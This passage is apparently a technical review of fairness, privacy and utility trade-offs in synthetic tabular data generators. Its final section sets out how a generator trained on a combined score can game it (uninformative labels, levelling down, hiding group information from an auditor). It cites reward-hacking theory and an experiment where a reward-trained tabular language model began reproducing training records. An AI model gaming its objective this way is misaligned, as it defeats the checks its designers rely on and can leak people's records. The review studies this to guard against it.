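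Adjusting the outputs gave the most stable balance between fairness and accuracy. The two best methods were reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions, and an adjustment that randomly changes some decisions in each group to equalise error rates. Both narrowed the gaps substantially across datasets and privacy levels while keeping accuracy fairly close to that of the uncorrected model. A third output method, which also tries to preserve the meaning of predicted probabilities, gave erratic results.

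The methods that change the data had more varied results. Reweighing reliably reduced the parity gap but lowered accuracy somewhat, and it did less to narrow the gap in true positive rates. Learning a new representation of each person came closest to parity but lost the most accuracy. On COMPAS, it sometimes removed one of the two outcomes, so the classifier couldn't be trained. The better of the two training methods preserved accuracy but narrowed the gaps only moderately, and tuning its settings made little difference.

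Angelozzi and Arcolezi also compared the stages on a single score, the distance from a perfect model with no errors and no gap:

score = √(0.5 × (1 − utility)² + 0.5 × gap²)

Utility is either accuracy or the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. The best output method beat the best data method in 73% of 11,088 comparisons and the best training method in 79%. Its average lead was 0.020 over the data methods and 0.029 over the training methods. Closing a 10-point gap completely at 80% accuracy improves the score by 0.017, so these leads are large enough to matter. But the comparison uses whichever method had the best test results at each stage, and a real user has to choose a method before seeing those results.

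The output methods had another advantage in the main experiments because Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned them on real records that had not gone through the private generator. The privacy guarantee therefore didn't cover the people in those records. When they tuned the methods on private synthetic records instead, the ranking of the stages held, although the noise had more effect when ε was below 1. The stable ranking is encouraging for a user who has only the synthetic table.

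No correction made up for a poor generator, because the information was lost before any fairness method could use it. Even with very weak privacy, corrected models trained on MST data were much less accurate than corrected models trained on real data. This fits the census results, where a single MST generator lowered overall AUC by 9.4 points at every privacy level.

The benchmark supports adjusting outputs for users who have a private table that was meant to be faithful. It doesn't show that such a table is a better starting point than a repaired one, because it includes no generators that repair data as they produce it.

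### Privatising first, then repairing

A publisher can also make a faithful copy first and then repair it, rather than leaving the repair to users. *SAFES* (Giddens and Liu, 2024) generates a differentially private table with AIM and then repairs it. The order matters because anything computed only from a differentially private output has the same privacy guarantee as that output. The publisher can therefore try many repairs on the private table without weakening anyone's privacy. It could also release both the faithful private table and a repaired version, so that users could choose the one that suits their needs.

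Their repair randomly changes some features and labels while keeping the overall distribution as close as possible to that of the private table. It limits the relative difference between groups' outcome rates to a tolerance η. On the loan table, η = 0.1 would allow repayment rates of about 52.4% and 47.6%, a gap of nearly 5 points, while η = 0.025 would allow about 1 point. The repair also limits how far each row can change. On Adult, it had only a small probability of lowering a person's income category or shifting their age by a decade, and it could never move their education by more than one stage.

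Giddens and Liu trained logistic regressions on the resulting data and tested them on real people. These are the results for men and women in Adult, averaged over repeated runs:

| Training data | Gap in the table's labels | Model's parity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 19.3 points | 18.0 points | 79.6% | 0.824 |
| Private, ε = 1 | 19.3 points | 18.3 points | 79.6% | 0.823 |
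| Private, ε = 1, repaired with η = 0.1 | 9.3 points | 12.7 points | 79.4% | 0.813 |
| Private, ε = 1, repaired with η = 0.025 | 2.2 points | 6.1 points | 78.5% | 0.788 |
| Private, ε = 0.01, no repair | 10.7 points | 4.6 points | 74.7% | 0.607 |

At ε = 1, privacy protection made the results almost no worse. At that setting, the stricter repair reduced the model's gap by two thirds and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. As in earlier experiments, the model's gap among real people remained larger than the gap in the repaired labels.

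The last row looks even fairer, but the model found only about 10% of the high earners. The result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Heavy noise can reduce disparity by destroying the signal, so anyone adding privacy as a third objective has to check for this.

COMPAS was harder to repair. At ε = 1 and η = 0.15, the race gap in predictions fell only from 27.0 to 21.8 points, while accuracy stayed at 67.0%. The repair was weak, narrowing the gap in the labels only from 11.4 to 9.0 points. With η = 0.08 and very strong privacy, about 30% of attempts failed because no repair could satisfy all the constraints.

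Giddens and Liu used only five columns of Adult and six of COMPAS, because both the generator and the repair become much harder to compute as columns are added. The loss from adding privacy was small on these tables but may be larger on wider ones.

### Repairing data from different generators

Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, applied four data repairs to the output of five generators. Their three education datasets covered 395 Portuguese school students, 5,550 students at the Open University and 21,792 US law students. They reported that the repairs improved fairness more on synthetic data than on real data, which appears to support using synthetic tables.

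The law school results suggest a simpler explanation. The fairness score below is 1 minus the average of three differences between racial groups, so higher is better. The scores after reweighing are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

| Training data | Fairness before | Fairness after reweighing | AUC after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
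| ADS-GAN, which avoids copying individuals closely | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| CTGAN, a standard adversarial generator | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| DistilGPT2, a small language model | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| DECAF | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| PATE-GAN, with ε = 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

CTGAN's 21.5% improvement was the largest in the study, but its data started out much less fair than the real records and ended at about the same level. After reweighing, all six sources had nearly equal fairness scores but very different AUCs. In this case, a generator that preserved predictive utility and left fairness to a later step gave the better result.

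Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DECAF balances fairness and privacy best, though they acknowledge its poor utility. Without repairs, models trained on its data had an AUC of 0.47 for the school students, 0.51 for the Open University and 0.71 for the law students, compared with 0.97, 0.62 and 0.84 for models trained on real records. Two of the four parts of their privacy score increase with distance from the real data, so synthetic data can score better on privacy because it matches the real data poorly. They also tested only repairs to the data, so their study doesn't show whether adjusting the models' outputs would have worked better.

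Evidence from healthcare data also suggests that the quality of the synthetic copy matters for fairness. *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, 2026) compared five generators on two tables, one of 10,000 people with heart attack as the outcome and one of 1,879 patients with diabetes as the outcome. Random forests trained on data from BayesBoost reached an accuracy of up to 0.88, compared with about 0.55 for those trained on data from the adversarial generators. BayesBoost also preserved fairness best. With some of the deep generators, the ratio that measures equalised odds differed from its ideal value of 1 by more than 100%.

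BayesBoost models how the columns depend on one another, then adds rows for under-represented patients and those whose outcomes are hard to predict, rather than only copying the data. This is close to what Andrey and colleagues ask for, since it aims to serve each group well without requiring equal rates of disease. The heart attack table was synthetic, so it is a weaker test of how well these generators copy real patient data.

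### Training on synthetic data again and again

Small copying errors matter more when one generator is trained on another's output. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot showed that repeated cycles of this training can create unfairness even when the original data are unbiased. Andrey and colleagues later found that a single round is enough to produce unequal errors, and that privacy noise can add to them.

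Chance errors can build up when each synthetic table is generated from the one before. Suppose each generator estimates a group's repayment rate from the previous table and draws a new table of the same size, so that any error carries over to the next round. If the rate starts at 40%, its standard deviation after ten rounds is about 5 percentage points in a group of 1,000 and about 15 in a group of 100. No step favours either group, and the average rate stays at 40%, but any particular table may badly misrepresent the smaller group.

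Training each new generator on the real records would stop these errors from accumulating. Under differential privacy, however, each such training run uses more of the privacy budget. A publisher with a fixed budget must either divide it among several releases, adding more noise to each, or reuse an earlier release and keep its errors.

### What later correction requires

Designers who correct unfairness in the data itself reply that later correction depends on people they don't control. Some won't know how to do it, and a lender that profits from the uncorrected model may not bother. The published comparisons don't measure this problem, because researchers applied every correction themselves.

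Even a willing user may not have the protected attribute. The output methods that did best in the July 2026 benchmark require each applicant's group when a decision is made. Many organisations don't collect this information, and US lenders may not base credit decisions on race or sex. These users have to use methods that require the attribute only during training, such as reweighing, which gave a less favourable balance between fairness and utility in the benchmark.

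A faithful synthetic table can help a lender that has never recorded its customers' race, provided the publisher keeps the race column. The lender could use the table to train a reweighted model, estimate how its features relate to race and outcome, or measure the likely disparity before using the model on anyone. It loses all of these options if the publisher drops the column to protect privacy, or if a generator makes race independent of everything else.

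Fairness still depends on users even after the table is repaired. As the credit score example showed, a model trained on repaired data can still treat real applicants unequally, and a careless user may believe the problem is gone.

The publisher's one advantage over later users is that it may know how the records came about. If the bank discovers that its staff recorded 200 of group b's repayers as defaulters, it can correct those rows before training the generator. Users can't discover this error from a faithful copy.

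## What a weighted sum of fairness and utility can and cannot find

A publisher that builds fairness into its generator has to decide how much usefulness to give up for it. Most methods express that decision as a weight. FairGAN and TabFairGAN, for example, both minimise some version of

utility loss + λ × unfairness

and leave the designer to set λ. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls such weighted sums the dominant approach to fairness in deep learning. A designer who tries enough weights might expect to see every good compromise between the two aims. But some compromises may never appear, whatever the weight, as Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, pointed out.

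### The generator that no weight selects

Suppose a publisher has three generators and scores each from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on fairness and on utility. The last three columns show the weighted sum for three values of λ.

| Generator | Utility loss | Unfairness | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Fair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

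The middle generator is on the Pareto front because neither of the others matches it on both fairness and utility. But no weighted sum ranks it first, because it beats the fair generator only if λ is below 0.67 and the faithful one only if λ is above 1.5.

On a chart with the two losses as axes, the ideal point is the corner where both are zero. Options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum moves that line towards the corner until only the last option is left on it. This can select options where the front bulges towards the corner, but not options in a dent, where the front curves away from it. The middle generator is in a dent, because it lies on the far side of the straight line joining the other two from the corner, so no choice of weights selects it.

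Wei and Niethammer recommend the Chebyshev rule, which minimises the larger of the two weighted losses instead of their sum:

max(utility loss, λ × unfairness)

With λ = 1, the middle generator has the lowest Chebyshev score, 0.6, while the faithful and fair generators both score 1. The middle generator also has the lowest score for any other λ between 0.6 and about 1.67. More generally, every option on the Pareto front minimises the Chebyshev score for some choice of weights.

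*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with three decision policies, each scored on the unfairness of its decisions and of the outcomes that follow. With the printed scores of (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5), a weighted sum misses the middle policy, while the Chebyshev rule finds all three. These scores illustrate the geometry correctly, but the final 0.5 looks like an error, because the model stated in the paper gives 0.9. With that value, the third policy would be worse than the first on both measures, and a weighted sum could find the two that remain.

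### How mixing fills the gap

Suppose a lender trains one model on the faithful generator's data and another on the fair generator's data, then tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which model to use. If the mixture's scores are the average of the two models' scores, it scores (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle generator on both fairness and utility. The middle generator is then no longer on the front, so the weighted sum should not select it.

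*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that choosing randomly between models works in general. The expected loss is the average of the models' losses, weighted by how often each is used. Mixing therefore fills every dent, and a weighted sum can reach every point on the resulting front. The parity gap can be even smaller than the weighted average of two models' gaps, because the gaps partly cancel if one model favours group a and the other favours group b.

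The lender has to toss the coin separately for each applicant, because a single toss to choose everyone's model would produce one of the two extremes rather than the compromise. Even with separate tosses, two applicants with identical records may get different answers, which the lender could find hard to defend.

A publisher can avoid random decisions by taking half of the table's rows from each generator. On the loan table, this gives the halfway mixture described earlier. If each extreme scores 1 on its worse measure, the mixture scores about 0.25 on both. It does this well because both measures, mutual information and KL divergence, are convex in the generator's conditional distribution, which is the rate at which it produces each outcome within each group.

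This convexity holds only if the group shares stay fixed. Suppose one table is 90% group a and has a repayment rate of 90% in both groups, while another is 10% group a and has a repayment rate of 10% in both. Neither has a parity gap. But in an equal blend of the two, 82% of group a and 18% of group b repay.

Predictive utility blends less smoothly, because a model trained on a blend of two tables can make the same decisions as a model trained on just one of them. Suppose 40% of one type of applicant repay in the faithful table and 70% in the fair one. A model trained on the faithful table rejects them all, and a model trained on the fair table approves them all. The blend has a repayment rate of 55%, so a model trained on it also approves them all.

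For classifiers, Sharma and colleagues prove that every option on the true front minimises error plus λ times the disparity for some weight λ. They start from an earlier result that the front is convex if repayment probabilities vary continuously, so that a lender can move its cut-offs gradually. One can draw a straight line through any point on a convex front so that every achievable option lies on one side, and the slope of that line gives λ. For demographic parity, λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population.

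The proof assumes that the lender knows each applicant's group and true repayment probability. It also uses the signed disparity, so λ is negative when the uncorrected rule favours the other group. The chosen option may tie with others, as in the first section's example of a lender who knows who will repay. Three of the policies there lose half a point of accuracy for each point of the gap they close, so all three have the same weighted sum at λ = 0.5. At any other weight, the lender chooses one of the two extremes.

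### Why dents can remain in practice

Real designers work with restricted models and limited data. With DECAF, for instance, a designer can cut a causal link or keep it, but not weaken it. This gives a handful of separate options, much like the three generators, and some may well lie in a dent in the trade-off curve, where no weighted sum can find them.

Hu and colleagues found large dents in the trade-off surface when they trained a small network to predict three torques for robot arms from one shared feature. They tried 100,000 random sets of weights on the three tasks. Nearly all the solutions did well on one or two tasks and badly on the rest, whereas two algorithms that adjust these weights during training found balanced solutions.

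Their theory suggests that this may be less of a problem with only two aims. For a network with a single shared feature, a weighted sum reaches the whole front if one can flip the signs of the tasks' best predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. With two tasks, one flip is always enough. But a parity gap isn't the kind of prediction loss they studied, so neither the failure nor the two-task result applies directly to fair generators.

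Training may also fail to minimise the chosen objective, because a neural network's loss is usually non-convex in its parameters. The Chebyshev rule doesn't solve this. Wei and Niethammer report that their Chebyshev training often produced networks that were worse than others on both aims, probably because of imperfect optimisation.

The evidence from real tables is thin and mixed. On Adult, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that can also reach dents in the front. The two methods produced similar fronts, but the second needed fewer settings to cover its front. Bian and colleagues found a bigger difference on 18,276 Belgian motor insurance policies, with premiums they generated from a formula. The weighted-sum and Chebyshev versions of their method had almost the same estimated revenue. The weighted sum removed all measured unfairness from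 the decisions but left 0.48 in the outcomes, while the Chebyshev version left 0.03 in the decisions and 0.18 in the outcomes. They tried only ten weights, so the weighted sum may have missed the more balanced Chebyshev policy because of a dent or because the weights were too far apart.

Hu and colleagues also cite several studies in which carefully tuned weighted sums matched or beat more elaborate methods. For a designer with two aims and a flexible model, finding a suitable weight is probably a bigger problem than non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

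### Why the weight is hard to choose

The earlier example with evenly spread repayment probabilities shows how misleading a weight can be. The lender minimises its error rate plus a weight λ times the parity gap, with the rate and the gap both written as fractions.

| λ | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 points | 71.25% |
| 0.025 | 18.75 points | 71.2% |
| 0.05 | 12.5 points | 70.9% |
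| 0.075 | 6.25 points | 70.5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 70% |

All the compromises come from weights between 0 and 0.1. A designer who tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would get the uncorrected rule once and exact parity ten times, and might wrongly conclude that nothing in between was possible.

Wei and Niethammer advise against evenly spaced weights for this reason. They spaced theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but many weights still gave nearly identical networks. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) finds that a weighted sum gives unevenly spaced solutions even on a front with no dents. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights step by step until the solutions are evenly spaced. In a test on two fronts that bulge away from the ideal point, evenly spaced weighted sums found only the two endpoints, while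 the Chebyshev rule found 16 different points. Those points already covered both fronts well, and adjusting the Chebyshev weights made their spacing almost perfectly even.

The units of the two terms also matter. On the loan table, full parity has a KL divergence of 0.02, whereas the original parity gap is 0.20. If a designer minimises the KL divergence plus λ times the gap, any λ above 0.2 leads to exact parity, so weighting the terms equally (λ = 1) removes the whole gap. Measuring the gap in percentage points would lower the threshold to 0.002.

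Wei and Niethammer put accuracy and fairness on the same scale by training once for accuracy alone and once for fairness alone. They record the lowest and highest values of each term and use them to rescale that term to run from 0 to 1. They found this rescaling crucial, but because they take the extremes from small batches of data, one unusual batch can stretch the scale.

Small batches also make the measured parity gap noisy. Wei and Niethammer trained on their recidivism data in batches of 150 people. If half of such a batch came from each group and both groups had a positive rate of 50%, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 8 points. Its absolute value would average 6.5 points even though the true gap was zero, so a penalty on the absolute value would keep changing a generator that had already reached parity. TabFairGAN's signed penalty can overshoot, but it avoids this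 problem because random errors in opposite directions cancel.

A weight that works for one generator can't be used to choose the weight for another. The three fair generators that Panagiotou and colleagues compared all have a fairness setting from 0 to 1. But it adjusts leaf probabilities in TabFairGDT and the size of a penalty in TabFairGAN, so the same value can have quite different effects.

### Setting a limit on the gap

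A designer who knows how much unfairness is acceptable can minimise the utility loss subject to that limit. This method can reach any point on the front, including those in dents. In the three-generator example, a limit of 0.6 on unfairness rules out the faithful generator and leaves the middle one as the most useful.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that designers should use limits whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A limit of 5 points has a plain meaning, and anyone can check whether a model meets it. A company that uses a weight instead could quietly relax its fairness requirement by lowering the weight and calling the change routine tuning, because a value such as 0.08 has no meaning on its own.

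One way to impose a limit is to let the weight change during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (gap − limit))

The weight rises while the gap is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the lending example, a limit of 5 points would bring λ to 0.08 without anyone needing to know that value in advance.

Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The closest one that met the requirement had 74% accuracy. A weight that changed during training hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy. They accept a finer search would probably have found a good fixed weight, but each extra attempt means training the model again. Changing the weight added only about 5% to the time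 of a single run.

On a front that bulges away from the ideal point, the simple update never converges, so the designer has to add a damping term. Noisy batches also make the weight fluctuate. Some limits are impossible to meet, and λ may then keep growing, which is a useful warning. A limit that holds throughout training may still fail on new people. This risk is greater when a fair generator's limit applies only to synthetic rows.

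Ramirez and colleagues would still use a penalty when fairness is a preference with no clear threshold. A precise limit is of little use to a publisher that can't say why 5 points is acceptable and 6 is not.

### What the Chebyshev rule needs

The Chebyshev rule still requires a weight, and it also requires the best achievable value of each loss, which the full rule subtracts before comparing the losses. In the lending example, the lowest possible error is 28.75% and the uncorrected gap is 25 points. Weighting the two equally without subtracting the lowest error would produce no fairness correction, because the error would always be the larger term. With the subtraction, the same weights reduce the gap to about 1 point.

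The best possible value of each objective is often unknown before training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which tests methods for balancing several objectives, uses estimates that it updates during training. For a fair generator, the lowest unfairness is usually zero, but finding the lowest utility loss takes a separate training run without the fairness objective.

The rule can also select a generator when a better one is available, because it counts only the larger loss. With equal weights, a generator with losses of (0.6, 0.3) ties with one with losses of (0.6, 0.6), although the first is better. Bian and colleagues break such ties by choosing the option with the smallest sum of losses.

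*Hybrid Neural Pareto Front (HNPF)* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) raises a different objection, that the Chebyshev rule assumes the losses add up to a constant. This seems to be a misreading, because Wei and Niethammer's formula doesn't require this.

### Letting a second objective choose the weights

*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) presents BADR, a method with two levels. The lower level trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the groups' prediction losses. The upper level adjusts those weights to improve whichever fairness measure the user has chosen, so the user doesn't set a weight or a limit.

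BADR is meant to prevent a form of levelling down. Tanji and colleagues added an ordinary fairness penalty to a logistic regression in tests on three samples of census employment data. The resulting models were inefficient because a different model could have predicted better for one sex without predicting worse for the other. BADR considers only models where no such improvement is possible.

This protection can rule out the fairness a user wants. In the lending example, exact parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 points in both groups, so any method that only allows solutions efficient between groups would exclude it. If the model can treat the groups separately, it can minimise each group's loss independently, so changing the weights has no effect. BADR therefore suits users who want to reduce a disparity without needlessly harming either group, but not those who must meet a fixed parity target.

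### Publishing the whole front

Wei and Niethammer's method produces a set of networks that range from the most accurate to the fairest, and they would let a regulator or another interested party pick one. Before choosing, that person can see how much each improvement in fairness reduces accuracy, which a weight or a limit doesn't show in advance.

The main drawback is the amount of computing. For each of three prediction tasks, Wei and Niethammer trained 1,500 networks at about half an hour each, one for every combination of 15 weights and 100 random splits of the data. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, only 44 of the 1,500 were on the final front. Some of those are probably there because of a lucky test split, so the front may look better than it would on new data. An analyst can check for this by scoring the chosen networks again on data not used in the selection.

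Singh and colleagues describe an older method, normal boundary intersection, that produces evenly spaced points whatever the units of the losses, and can also find points in dents. But they consider it too slow for large problems.

Generators such as TabFairGDT and UDF-MIX can produce a full set of options with much less computation, because they don't need retraining for each setting. A publisher could then release several tables, each with the accuracy and parity gap of a model trained on it and tested on real records. As with Giddens and Liu's method, repairing one private copy to different degrees would use no extra privacy budget, but testing on real records would use some unless those records are already public.

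## How a generator can raise a combined score by gaming one term

A combined score can miss good compromises, and it can also rank a useless option first. Suppose 24% of the people in a table have the positive outcome. A model trained on one synthetic copy of the table is 85% accurate on real people, with a parity gap of 18 points. A model trained on another copy predicts the negative outcome for everyone, so its predictions carry no information, yet it is 76% accurate and has no parity gap. In the scores below, both terms run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

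| Combined score | Useful model | Model that always says no |
|---|---|---|
| Average of accuracy and (1 − gap) | 0.835 | 0.880 |
| Product of the two | 0.697 | 0.760 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Average, with rescaled balanced accuracy | 0.680 | 0.500 |
| Product, with rescaled balanced accuracy | 0.443 | 0 |

The useless model, which always predicts the same class, wins the first three comparisons because it still has an accuracy of 0.76. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of negative cases that the model gets right, so a model that always predicts the same class scores 0.5. Suppose the useful model scores 0.77. Doubling each score and subtracting 1 gives 0.54 for the useful model and 0 for the useless one, which reverses the order. The rescaled score equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is how Matsui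 Smola and Smola measure predictive signal.

If the score is accuracy minus λ times the gap, the constant model wins whenever λ is above 0.5. With the rescaled measure, it wins only when λ is above 3, so rescaling widens the range of safe λ values but doesn't remove the problem.

Training can also reach the constant model gradually, because it favours any change that raises the score. Suppose a change to the generator makes the useful model predict "no" for a random tenth of people. Accuracy falls by 0.9 points and the gap by 1.8, so the average of accuracy and (1 − gap) rises by about half a point. Each further tenth raises the average by the same amount.

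On the Adult dataset, predicting a low income for everyone would score about 0.875 on the same average. Li and colleagues did not use such a score, but their results would give 0.82 for a model trained on real records, 0.87 for one trained on DECAF's data and 0.88 for one trained on UDF-MIX's data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's distance score, which squares both terms, does rank the useful model in the example first, but only narrowly, at 0.166 against 0.170 (lower is better). Their F1 version separates the two models clearly, because F1 is zero for a model that never predicts the positive outcome.

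### Routes open to a generator

The simplest way for a generator to game the score is to produce uninformative labels. Suppose it gives every synthetic person a 24% chance of the positive outcome, whatever their features. "No" is then the likelier label for everyone, so a model trained for accuracy predicts "no" every time. The table would still pass several other checks, since each column matches the real one and the labels have no parity gap. Labelling every row "no" has the same effect on the model but is easier to notice. In both cases, the model would have an AUC of 0.5 on real records.

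A generator can also raise the combined score by losing variety. In the earlier credit score example, 70% of group a and 30% of group b have high scores, and in both groups 75% of high scorers and 25% of low scorers repay. Suppose the generator produces only high scorers. The labels then show parity, because 75% of each group repays. But the rows include no low scores, so a model trained on them approves everyone. Its accuracy on real applicants is 50%, compared with 75% for a model trained on the real table, while the parity gap falls from 40 points to zero. The average of accuracy and (1 − gap) therefore rises from 0.675 to 0.75. Each synthetic row looks real, so checking rows one at a time can't reveal that the low scorers are missing.

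A generator can also make a narrower omission by dropping only one group's hard cases. In the same example, a model that approves high scorers accepts 87.5% of group a's repayers but only 56% of group b's, because 175 of every 1,000 people in group b are repayers with low scores. If the generator leaves out 143 of those 175, the true positive rates on the synthetic rows become equal and accuracy in group b rises from 75% to 87.5%. Both terms of the score improve, but the model still approves the same real applicants. A parity check on the labels would catch this, because the base-rate gap in the synthetic table grows from 20 to 30 points.

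A generator can equalise performance by levelling down, breaking the link between features and outcome in the group the model predicts better. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 in group a and 0.70 in group b, and the score averages the mean AUC with 1 minus the difference between the groups. The score starts at 0.825. The generator then redraws a random third of group a's labels without regard to features. On the synthetic rows, the AUC in group a falls to 0.70 and the score rises to 0.85, although nobody in group b is better off. The harm to real people in group a is harder to predict. With enough data, a model could still learn the right ranking from the remaining labels, but not if the generator redrew all of the group's labels.

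Generators such as FairGAN train against an auditor that predicts each person's group from the other columns. They can succeed by leaving group information in a form this auditor can't detect. Suppose two yes-or-no columns always match in group a and always differ in group b, while each answer is equally common in both groups. A logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each column, predicts the group no better than chance, but a decision tree that uses both columns can predict it every time. A lender's model could pick up the same pattern if it helped predict repayment. Even a strong auditor fails on the copy from *Beyond Privacy* with a randomly filled group column, because the audit relies on that false column.

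When mutual information measures unfairness, a generator can lower it by making one group rare. On the loan table, cutting group b to a tenth of the rows lowers mutual information from 0.020 to 0.007 nats without changing either group's repayment rate. The KL penalty used by Li and colleagues should prevent this. Shrinking group b that far adds 0.51 nats of divergence and removes only 0.013 nats of mutual information, so it improves the combined score only if β is below about 0.025. Li and colleagues used values of 0.1 and above in the results described earlier. UDF-MIX prevents such shrinking by keeping the original group sizes.

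### What the theory rules out

Menon and Williamson found a loophole in fairness measures that check for disparity in only one direction. Suppose a designer wants group b's approval rate to be at least 80% of group a's, and a model approves 10% of group a and 90% of group b. The ratio is 9, so the model passes, although its decisions strongly indicate which group a person belongs to. Reversing every decision gives a ratio of 0.11, which fails. Menon and Williamson call a model an anti-classifier if it looks fair but would look unfair with its decisions reversed.

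Their remedy is to score both the model and its negation and keep the worse result. For the signed parity gap, this amounts to using the absolute value, which would remove any reward for overshooting in TabFairGAN's penalty. But they also show that, for a broad class of measures, completely random decisions get the best corrected score. Only the accuracy term can then rule out such decisions, and whether it does depends on how it scores useless models.

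In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a substitute score, or proxy, is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true value. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot can raise it by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, which lowers the true value from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no change of rooms can raise the proxy while lowering the true value.

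That second proxy is safe only because the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If the robot could also act at random, cleaning the attic half the time instead of always cleaning the kitchen would raise the proxy from 0 to 0.5 and lower the true value from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every random policy is available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two is constant. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't change this.

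The proof relies on the expected reward being a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how often the robot takes each action. The average score of a synthetic table's rows is also a weighted sum, with each type of row weighted by its frequency, so a similar argument applies to row-by-row scores. A parity gap isn't an average of this kind, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

The definition is also strict because it covers any harmful improvement that exists, whether or not training would find it. Training sometimes does find one, and Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments, the true value rose with the proxy at first and then collapsed, so good early results don't guarantee good later ones. With a finite list of options, some informative proxy is always safe, but the one the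 designer chooses may not be. A publisher comparing five finished tables can at least test each one directly.

Adding more fairness criteria leaves fewer ways to game the score but can't eliminate them all. The main theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola concerns criteria that compare the average of some quantity in the two groups. Each quantity defines a direction in an abstract space, and the difference between the groups' data is a vector in that space. The data meet a criterion when this vector has no component in the criterion's direction. If the data meet every criterion on a finite list but the groups' data still differ, the whole difference lies in directions the list doesn't cover, and the data must fail a further criterion whose direction matches the difference.

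In the example of two yes-or-no columns that match in one group and differ in the other, the groups pass both criteria that compare a column's average but fail the one that compares how often the columns match. Those three criteria are enough to establish that the two columns have the same distribution in both groups. Twenty yes-or-no columns would need more than a million criteria, and no finite number is enough for continuous columns.

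The theorem also shows that if the criteria follow the directions in which the data vary most, the largest difference that can go undetected shrinks as more criteria are added. The theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, even one that affects no one's loan. It proves that some differences can go unchecked, but a generator may never produce them.

### Evidence from generators trained on rewards

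No controlled experiment appears to have rewarded a table generator for both fairness and utility and then tested whether it games the combined score. UDF-DPO comes closest, since it rewards low mutual information and applies a KL penalty, but Li and colleagues did not look for gaming. The evidence that such a generator would game its score is therefore limited to theory and analogy with generators optimised for other goals.

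The nearest analogy is a table generator rewarded for realism. *Self-Improving Tabular Language Models via Iterative Reward-Guided Post-Training* (Long, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model already trained to write table rows. In each round, the model writes a batch of rows, and a random forest trained to tell real rows from synthetic ones scores them. The rows it classifies with the least certainty get the highest reward, and further training makes rows like them more likely. The forest is normally trained on one set of synthetic rows and scores another. It is also retrained every round, because the generator could otherwise adapt to the weaknesses of a fixed scorer.

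To see what happens without this separation, they let the forest score the same synthetic rows it had learned from. The table compares the two versions. The distance is the Wasserstein distance between the synthetic and real data, so lower is better. The attack AUC measures how well an attacker can tell which real records the generator trained on, where 0.5 is chance. The last column is the AUC of a model trained on the synthetic records and tested on real ones.

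| Dataset | Distance: separate rows, same rows | Attack AUC: separate rows, same rows | Model AUC: separate rows, same rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.038, 0.018 | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.920, 0.904 |
| Shoppers | 0.254, 0.036 | 0.48, 0.78 | 0.904, 0.896 |
| Default | 0.421, 0.018 | 0.51, 0.81 | 0.777, 0.771 |
| Magic | 0.048, 0.031 | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.904, 0.901 |

With the same rows, the synthetic data looked much closer to the real data but revealed far more about who was in the training set. The generator had probably begun to reproduce training records. Predictive utility fell clearly on Adult but only slightly on the other datasets, and the drop on the last two is within the noise. A second distance measure would have shown the problem, since it became five times worse on Adult.

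In another experiment from the same study, Long and colleagues replaced the forest with a reward for being close to the nearest real record. Copying real records exactly would have maximised the reward, yet the attack stayed near chance on all five datasets. A generator therefore does not always exploit an obvious loophole, at least at this scale of training.

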